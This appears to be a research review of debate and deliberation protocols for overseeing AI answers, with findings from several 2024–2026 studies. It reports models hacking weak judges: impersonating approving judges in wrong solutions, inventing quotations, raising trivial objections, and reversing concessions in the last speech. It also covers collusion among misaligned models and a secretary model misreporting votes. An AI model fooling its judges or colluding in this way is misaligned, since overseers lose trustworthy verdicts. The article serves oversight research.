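Best-of-N also cannot reproduce everything that happens in training. It selects only from drafts the model already writes, and it treats each question separately, whereas a model in training can develop a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others.

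### Better answers and worse verdicts

In 2026, Wells, Velja and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as both proposer and critic on competition maths problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training. It finished higher than in training where the judge assessed the proposer alone, but lower than in training where the reward came from the true answers. The published comparison used one run of each method.

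Meanwhile, the judge became much less accurate in the longer version of the debate. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more right answers. Sometimes the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then declared it wrong in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer kept improving, presumably because the judge was still more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones.

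Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words). Their own study, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, used harder problems and more capable models.

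### Alice, Bob and a frozen judge

The DeepMind game has these steps:

1. Alice, the proposer, reads a maths problem, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
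4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six verdicts favour Alice, it gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

The rewards add up to one, so the game is in effect zero-sum. A single model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both parts and learns from both. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The debating model starts slightly below that level and soon surpasses it. Training with the judge never uses the true answers.

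In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that users of the trained model would see only Alice's solution. Bob is there to improve the reward, so they don't mind if Bob lies, as long as Alice's answers get better. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney who must make the strongest case regardless of the truth.

The table shows the highest accuracy on held-out problems:

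| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution only | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the judge-only peak, but acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

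A gain of two points is small, and what happened after accuracy peaked matters more. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy soon peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with Bob, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. On tasks without an answer key, developers could not see the peak and so would not know when to stop training. They would need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall with further training.

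The judge also stayed reliable for much longer when it read Bob's critiques. The researchers tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones, the coefficient is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

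This measure is about 0.21 for a judge who accepts 370 of 608 right answers and rejects 238 of 392 wrong ones. In the DeepMind study, it fell steadily without Bob but stayed stable much longer with Bob.

### What Alice learned without Bob

In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order from 1 to 9, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch.

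Alice reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain and that letter 9 would be typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places, or it may already be typed, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over every set of remaining letters gives 704 orders.

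Alice surrounded the wrong answer with approving comments, some written as if by the judge or by Bob. One was "Bob can't find flaws", although this version of the game had no Bob. The judge accepted the solution. About 90% of Alice's solutions included such impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

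In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the ability to earn the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than the ability to find right answers. They suggest this is because exploiting a weakness in the judge works on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with certain problems.

When Bob took part, Alice did not develop these impersonations, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to raise trivial objections, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers, but these rarely swayed a majority of the judge's eight verdicts.

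### Why Bob needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting Bob to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote much longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

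Bob has an advantage because it sees Alice's solution before choosing an attack, while Alice has to prepare for every possible attack. A word limit reduces this advantage, but it may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. The limit worked for competition maths, where a critic can often point to one bad step, but it could be a serious problem for research plans or long programs. Carro and colleagues still describe it as an open challenge to prevent models from exploiting the judge.

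The results therefore give some support to both sides of the dispute. Having an opponent improved the trained answers, as supporters of debate predicted, but the opponent also learned to persuade by means other than being right. Even with the limit, Bob used bold text and capital letters to demand that the judge reject Alice's solution.

### Weaker judges and instructions to deceive

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Bob's critique still helped, and letting Alice reply to it helped more, although a reply had made no difference with the normal judge. With both the critique and the reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and no reply.

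This supports rebuttals more strongly than the answer-time experiments did, but the exchanges were often unpleasant to read. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Alice responded with capital letters and its own accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with Alice's reply than without it.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to hide an error in its solution and end with a wrong answer. Early in training, Alice followed these instructions, sometimes revealing them with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode the instructions, and Alice's accuracy reached about the same peak as usual. This also happened without Bob, though debate again did better at preventing later judge hacking.

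Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because the model was instructed to deceive and had not learned a habit of deceiving. It was also easier to win by being right than by defending a planted error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge instead of competing. They hope training can start before models are inclined to do this.

Debate training also has drawbacks. Only half of each training batch improves Alice's solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable. The judge and the model were closely related, and every problem had a definite answer, so the experiments do not show how debate training would work on subjective questions, or with people judging a model far more capable than themselves.

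### Training prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models for prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. They started with a 1-billion-parameter model. The models debated questions about long texts, and more capable models acted as the final judge by checking the simplest claims.

The game did not develop as the theory suggests it should. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and it often gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the text. The prover's reward stayed negative or close to zero. In one debate, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the second was not directly related to the first. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did not learn reliably either.

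Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at equilibrium may be impossible to learn with ordinary training methods. They describe the failure as structural, but their results don't show whether it was structural or came from ineffective training. The prover hardly changed during training, so it had little chance to find either a good strategy or a dishonest one. Guan and Hou also list small models, short debates and poor subclaims among their limitations. They rewarded the estimator directly for matching verified labels on subclaims, whereas in the theory it competes against the prover.

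The experiment shows that the models need skills that the protocol's theorems assume they have. A prover has to break an argument into relevant parts before anyone can test whether the incentives keep it honest. Guan and Hou recommend first training the estimator on a fixed set of good subclaims, then letting the two models adapt to each other.

### Training models to collaborate

Collaborative exchange has so far relied mostly on prompts, and the DeepMind study shows that a prompt may matter little once training begins. Bob's default instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Bob often conceded at first, but late in training it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a Bob instructed to attack. Training rewarded Bob only for votes against Alice, so Bob learned to seek those votes.

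A collaborative model would therefore need a collaborative reward. One candidate is the scheme that Elasky and colleagues proposed for a critic who is free to agree. It is a mixed-sum reward, because both models can lose. With a value of 1 for each gain or loss, it works like this:

| Outcome | Proposer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree and the judge sides with the proposer | +1 | −1 |
| They disagree and the judge sides with the critic | −1 | +1 |
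| They agree on a right answer | 0 | 0 |
| They agree on a wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the critic thinks the answer is right with probability p, and the judge settles disagreements correctly with probability q. If the critic agrees, its expected reward is −(1 − p). If it objects, it wins with probability (1 − p)q + p(1 − q). Agreeing therefore gives a higher expected reward only if p is greater than 2q/(4q − 1). With a perfect judge, the critic should agree when it is more than 67% sure that the answer is right. With a judge who is right 80% of the time, the threshold is 73%, and with one who is right 60% of the time, it is 86%. If the judge is guessing, the critic should object unless it is certain.

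The reward encourages honest agreement only if the judge is fairly good. The proposer also gets nothing for a right answer that the critic accepts, but gains 1 if the critic wrongly attacks it and loses. Taken literally, this favours solutions that are right but look wrong. A small bonus for agreeing on right answers could correct this.

On tasks without known answers, the penalty for a shared error also depends on the judge noticing it. If the judge accepts whatever the models agree on, two copies of a model could avoid nearly every penalty by never objecting to each other.

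No published experiment appears to have trained models with a reward that penalises shared errors. The closest is some preliminary DeepMind runs that allowed draws, which did no better than training Alice without a critic. This is only indirect evidence, because allowing draws is not the same as penalising shared errors. Runs with a critic that did not learn also failed to beat the judge-only baseline, whereas Arcadia found that such a critic was enough. This may be because a model in training can learn to get past a fixed critic, while best-of-N selection only chooses among existing drafts.

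Other researchers have trained models to find answers together. *ACC-Debate* (2024) trains a team of models to solve problems over several rounds of conversation. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains critics to be right where the models that answered first were wrong. The main part of a critic's reward compares its correctness with the other models' average. If only a quarter of the other models are right, a critic with the right answer gains 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5. If they are all right, it gains nothing by agreeing and loses 2 if it is wrong. This reward encourages useful second opinions, but it requires known answers and does not teach the critic to explain itself to a weaker judge.

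Kenton and colleagues tested a reward for informing the judge in a side experiment. They kept Alice's model fixed and rewarded Bob whenever the judge reached the true verdict, so Bob had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. Bob improved only slowly. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for that alone, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. The judge's feedback may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict.

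## Combining deliberation with a debate stage

Some designs use deliberation and debate in separate stages to try to avoid the drawbacks of each. The models first deliberate to find candidate answers and the exact point in dispute, then debate whatever they could not settle. The Nyaya school of Indian philosophy already had separate words for cooperative discussion (*vada*) and competitive debate (*jalpa*). *Pramana* (2026), which trains language models on Nyaya reasoning, proposes a protocol for each but leaves testing them to future work.

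### A design in six steps

Suppose two models disagree about whether a program is correct. The program should merge closed intervals that overlap or touch, so (1, 2) and (2, 3) should become (1, 3). It does this, but it also merges (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). Gozel (2026) reports such a program in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, but the debate below is hypothetical.

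1. **Separate answers.** Each model answers alone and gives its reasons. Model A says the program is correct because it passes every supplied test. Model B says it is wrong. The system saves both answers, and neither model can edit them later.
2. **A check for disagreement.** If the answers match, the process ends there. Here they differ.
3. **Joint exploration.** The models pool what they know, without having to win or to agree. They find that they agree on what the program does to both pairs of intervals, and A concedes that no supplied test covers the second pair.
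4. **A written statement of the dispute.** The models write down what they agree on, what they still dispute and the best reason on each side. The question is now whether (1, 2) and (3, 4) touch. A says they do, because no whole number lies between 2 and 3. B says they don't, because the number 2.5 lies between them.
5. **A debate.** The models argue about that question only.
6. **A verdict.** The judge reads the statement, the debate and the saved first answers, and decides.

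The judge starts with a question about a whole program and ends with one about two pairs of numbers. The early steps resemble Jiang and colleagues' Disagreement Resolution protocol, but the models in that protocol usually settled the dispute themselves.

The written statement is also the weakest part of the design. If the program has another bug that neither model has noticed, a debate about touching intervals will draw the judge's attention away from it.

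### When deliberating first pays

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with two options each. Both are right on 700, both are wrong on 100, and they disagree on 200. A judge hears a debate on each disagreement and picks the right answer 75% of the time, which brings the total to 850 right answers. Even a perfect judge would reach 900, because the models don't debate the 100 questions they both got wrong.

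Now suppose deliberation settles 120 of the disputes first. The total depends on how accurate each stage is:

| How the 200 disputes end | Right answers among them | Total right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate settles all 200 at 75% | 150 | 850 |
| Deliberation settles 120 at 70%, debate settles 80 at 75% | 84 + 60 | 844 |
| Deliberation settles 120 at 80%, debate settles 80 at 75% | 96 + 60 | 856 |
| Deliberation settles 120 at 70%, debate settles 80 at 85% | 84 + 68 | 852 |

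In the second row, deliberation results in six fewer right answers because it is less accurate than the judge on the cases it settles. It could make up for this by stating the remaining disputes more clearly, but the judge would then have to be right on 82.5% of them to match the number of right answers without deliberation.

The disputes that deliberation settles are also likely to be the easier ones, so the judge would probably have done better than average on them too. If the judge would have been right on 80% of those 120 disputes, an overall accuracy of 75% means it would be right on only 67.5% of the other 80, and the two-stage total falls to 838. A fair test therefore has to compare deliberation with the judge on the same disputes.

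Deliberation may still be worth it if it saves enough money. Suppose deliberation costs 4 units per question and debate costs 10. Debating all 200 disputes costs 2,000 units. Deliberating on all 200 and then debating the remaining 80 costs 1,600, which is a fifth less, but results in six more errors. With these numbers of disputes, the two-stage design is cheaper whenever deliberation costs less than 60% as much as debate.

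The same arithmetic explains why most designs use debate only for contested questions. The models are right on 87.5% of the 800 answers they agree on, so a judge who also reviewed those would improve the total only by being more accurate than the models already are.

No published trial appears to have compared a two-stage design against both deliberation alone and debate alone using equal resources. Researchers have tested several of its parts, though often with models that discuss a question among themselves instead of competing before a weaker judge.

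### Deciding what to debate

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the published method closest to the full design. Two different models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, answer separately, and the process ends if their answers match. Otherwise they criticise each other's reasoning until they agree or get stuck. They count as stuck if they swap answers two rounds in a row, as GPT-4o and Claude did on the puzzle about making 24, or if neither changes its answer for two rounds. More models then vote. Some see only the question, and a larger number read a summary of the discussion.

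This design scored 54.0% on a set of graduate science questions, while the best rival method using the same two models scored 51.0%, a difference of six questions. On competition mathematics, it led 85.2% to 81.2%. The whole process is still aimed at consensus, however, because it ends whenever the models agree. When they agreed, usually within one round, they were right more than 75% of the time, so many of their shared answers could still be wrong.

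Comparing answers requires running two models on every question. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by using one model's confidence to decide when to start a debate. A leader answers alone, and the system checks the probability it gave to each piece of its final answer. If the lowest probability is below a threshold, or the probabilities are spread too widely over alternatives, another agent attacks the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still too low, a further agent offers support, and an "expert" may follow. The exchange stops as soon as the leader's confidence is high enough.

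On 500 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote of seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Three models discuss every problem, then vote | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Exchange only when the leader is unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The lead over the vote is four problems and could be chance. The difference in token use is much clearer, since the triggered exchange used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote. With GPT-4.1-mini, the three multi-agent methods scored within half a point of each other.

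Yoa and colleagues prove that the gain over the leader alone is at least the product of three quantities: how often the leader is unsure, how often a consulted agent then has the right answer, and how much seeing that answer helps. If these are 20%, 50% and 30 percentage points, the gain is at least 3 points. The proof assumes that an exchange does no harm on average when no consulted agent is right, which is a strong assumption given how often models in other experiments gave up right answers.

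A confidence trigger also misses confident mistakes. Answers given with at least 99% confidence would normally skip the exchange, but in a check that combined both models, they were right only 85.5% of the time. This matters more for oversight than for saving tokens, because a model deceiving the judge could be fully confident in its answer.

*iMAD* (2025) instead uses a trained classifier to decide when to start a debate. On a broad knowledge test, the classifier missed about half of the useful debates. On 3.4% of questions it started a debate that fixed an error, and on another 3.5% it skipped a debate that would have helped.

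### Exploring without forcing agreement

Joint exploration can probably be short. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. Three agents talking for three rounds beat one agent by 3 to 7 points on three of the four tests, but they had no lead over a vote of nine separate answers.

A team that converges quickly has not necessarily explored well. In March 2026, Zargari Marandi, in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three models forecast the effect of 20 events on American inflation, with five runs per event. In one format, models could read what others had just written in the same round. In another, they saw only the previous round. A third format added a judge model that ranked the speakers and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second round. The study measured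 how often a model explicitly agreed or disagreed with another, how varied the wording of their arguments was, and how far their forecasts converged:

| Format | References to others | Variety of arguments | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same round visible | 0.320 | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| Previous round visible | 0.282 | 0.640 | 0.359 |
| Previous round, ranked speakers | 0.256 | 0.639 | 0.647 |
| No interaction | – | 0.717 | 0.325 |

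The models converged most in the format with the fewest references to other speakers, and their arguments varied most when they did not interact at all. Zargari Marandi describes this as a trade-off between interaction and convergence.

The convergence score is hard to interpret. It measures the proportional fall in the variance of the forecasts and cannot go below zero, so random changes raise its average. Models that never saw each other's forecasts still scored 0.325. Silencing a speaker may also reduce the variance without persuading any model. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show which format produced better forecasts.

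More direct evidence supports passing disagreements on to the debate. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, gave debating models a shared memory containing planted contradictions. Such memories usually return one winning fact, which hides the conflict from the debaters. When the memory instead returned a ranked list of the conflicting facts, the F1 score rose by 0.34 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.41) at equal cost. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122 poisoned items.

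The first measurement showed a gain of only 0.084 because a retrieval limit excluded three-quarters of the contradictions. A written statement of the dispute can similarly fail if the exploration never finds the conflict. Real disagreements may also be harder to find than planted ones.

### Teams, councils and juries

*TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025* (Saraç, Mergen and Kutlu, 2025) compared deliberation and debate formats on the task of deciding whether a tweet contained a scientific claim, referred to a study, or mentioned a scientific entity such as a university. In the council format, five small models voted and stopped if at least 80% agreed. Otherwise a chairperson model summarised the discussion and the members voted again, for up to five rounds. In the two-sided format, two models argued before a third. In team debate, the members of each team conferred in private before arguing, so this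 format was a small version of deliberation followed by debate.

| Format | Average F1 on 137 tweets |
|---|---|
| Council of small models | 0.863 |
| Team debate, small models | 0.831 to 0.842 |
| Two-sided debate, small models | 0.792 to 0.815 |
| Two-sided debate, o4-mini and Claude 4 | 0.855 |
| Best small model alone | 0.739 |

Conferring before the debate seems to have helped, but the teams had six to ten speakers and the two-sided debates had only two, so the extra speakers may account for some of the gain. The comparison also leaves out a plain vote of the five council members, which would show whether their discussion added anything. Only 26 tweets contained a scientific claim, so classifying a few of them differently could change the ranking. On the official test set, the council's F1 for scientific claims fell from 0.876 to 0.727, and it ranked eighth of ten, though it came first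 at detecting references to studies.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) puts the debate first. Advocates argue for two competing answers, a moderator scores their arguments, and five jurors read the transcript. The jurors vote separately without conferring, despite the word "Deliberate" in the title. Each has an assigned persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur. In the quick version, three advocates per side write in parallel for a single round. In the longer version, one advocate per side argues for up to five rounds, but the debate ends early if the gap between the two scores stops changing or the token budget runs out.

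On a set of conversation tasks, a single GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with human preferences 72.5% of the time. The quick version reached 85.1% and the longer version 86.3%, using about 3.6 and 5.5 times as many tokens. In the longer version, 58% of debates stopped by the second round. Forcing them to continue changed only 6% of verdicts, so the stopping rule saved money with little loss of accuracy.

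Whether the debate itself helped is less clear. Harrasse and colleagues report that one juror without a persona scored 72.5%, five jurors without personas 81.3%, and five with personas 85.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from adding jurors. The single juror also scored the same as the single judge, which had no debate to read, so either that juror didn't read a debate or reading one made no difference. To isolate the effect of the debate, the experiment would need five jurors that read only the two answers.

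### A judge who answers first

A judge that reads a persuasive answer before thinking about the question may find it hard to reason independently. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics with answers from a model that had learned to win the judge's approval. The judge, Qwen3-4B, could see the proposed answer throughout. It accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to work out each problem again, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two.

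The improvement occurs because a judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. If its own answer is independent, its false positive rate cannot exceed its error rate on those problems. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%.

This is an unusually easy case for oversight, because a judge that can solve 93% of the problems hardly needs a stronger model's help. On programming problems, Zhou selected the candidate the judge rated highest out of 16 and compared how often the judge approved it with how often it passed hidden tests. Having the judge answer the problem first reduced the gap between these rates from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

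Gozel found the same limit with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A search process kept the programs that scored best on a mixture of visible tests and the judge's opinion. In the interval task, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in the other scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge praised one program for merging (1, 2) and (3, 4). When the judge had to solve the task first, the number of such high-scoring failures fell to zero in both runs.

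On a second task, reading durations written as text, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input. Having the judge answer first raised the number of faulty high-scoring programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Gozel recommends first testing the judge on a few tasks with known answers, which cost about 15 pence for Opus 4.8. In that test, Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its success on that task may have depended on which solution it happened to commit to. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times.

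Neither experiment included a debate. In the six-step design, the judge could answer the narrow question, whether (1, 2) and (3, 4) touch, before reading the debate about it. A weak judge is more likely to answer that correctly than to write a correct program. But if the verdict had to match this first answer, the debate could not affect the verdict. So the judge would have to be free to change its answer, perhaps with a written reason, and that would remove some of the protection.

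### Drafting a text with no single right answer

Some disputes have no correct answer for a judge to find. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had models draft a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, one model played five debaters with different political outlooks and a neutral secretary. Half the sessions added an authoritarian character called the Hegemon. The protocol has five phases:

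1. Each debater drafts three or four articles alone, and the secretary pools them without names.
2. The debaters react to the pool without seeing each other's reactions, and the secretary maps where they agree and conflict.
3. Each debater reads this summary and makes a final argument.
4. The secretary writes the constitution from the map and the final arguments.
5. The debaters vote on every clause and give reasons.

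Forty sessions with six families of models produced 627 clauses, about half of which closely resembled an opening proposal. To find out what the discussion added, Ricaud and Galushko had other models write one draft from the opening proposals alone and another from the later phases. The discussion shifted the emphasis slightly. For example, clauses on non-discrimination rose from 4.2% to 6.9% of the total. A separate comparison found no change in novelty between proposals from the start and end of the debate.

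The Hegemon did not reliably oppose the other participants. In two of the six model families, it voted for every clause, and its opening proposals were as cooperative as everyone else's. In another family it voted against 94% of clauses, but a single vote could not defeat a clause, and the constitutions had the same themes with or without the Hegemon. Anyone using a design that depends on an opponent needs to check that the opponent actually opposes.

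Procedure had more influence. The digital rights expert supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a debater, compared with about 15% for most of the others. Its file name came first alphabetically, so its proposals were always at the top of the secretary's list. The secretary also misreported some votes, which the researchers could correct because the debaters' own votes and reasons were on file.

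*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a similar attempt to reach agreement on ethical dilemmas, with models playing the people affected. Three rounds of debate alone led to full consensus in only 6% of cases. In a later set of 60 debates, 38 needed a further stage in which the models combined their proposals and voted. Of those 38, 35 ended in full consensus. The protocol records who refused a proposal and why.

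### When the dispute disappears too early

The main danger of deliberating first is that the models may settle on a wrong answer, so their dispute never reaches the debate stage. The judge then sees a shared answer that looks the same as a correct one.

A model that changes its answer may not have been persuaded. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of answers switched to match, depending on the model. In three of the four models, the unstated middle step, in this case Spain, was still clearly detectable in the model's internal activity after the switch. This shows that stated agreement can hide relevant information. It does not prove that the model privately kept its first answer, since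 it could have worked out "Spain" again from the question.

Keeping a model's first answer in view can make it much less likely to give in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when Ni and Zou hid it. This safeguard will not work for every model, since Llama 3.1 8B gave in 90% of the time even with its answer in view.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) offers a formula for when a group can recover from a wrong majority. Let c be the rate at which agents keep their disagreement to themselves, γ the net rate at which they correct towards the right answer, and a the rate at which they adopt an answer as their own after stating it. Discussion can overturn a wrong first majority only if c is below

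c* = γ/(γ + a)

For example, the limit is 0.4 when γ = 0.2 and a = 0.3. Telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion. Turning off their step-by-step reasoning, which had made them less willing to reconsider a minority answer, also increased the gain.

Asking models for a second private answer after deliberation gives them another chance to disagree. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), models answer alone, talk in groups of three, and then answer alone again. Before the final answer, each model receives its first answer, the transcript, and a reminder that it may keep its original answer, adopt the group's or choose another. A two-stage design could send the question to debate whenever these final private answers differ, even if the group had announced a consensus.

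The system can also save the reasons for an abandoned answer and show them to the judge, so the judge knows that the models disagreed before they agreed. For important questions, it could assign a model to defend the abandoned answer, or use a critic that is free to agree.

Developers can test whether deliberation is more accurate than the debate judge on the disputes it settles. Using questions with known answers, they can send a random sample of the settled disputes to debate anyway and compare the judge's verdicts with the answers the models agreed on. In the 1,000-question example, deliberation gets 36 of its 120 settled disputes wrong, so a sample of 40 would contain about 12 errors, enough for a rough comparison.
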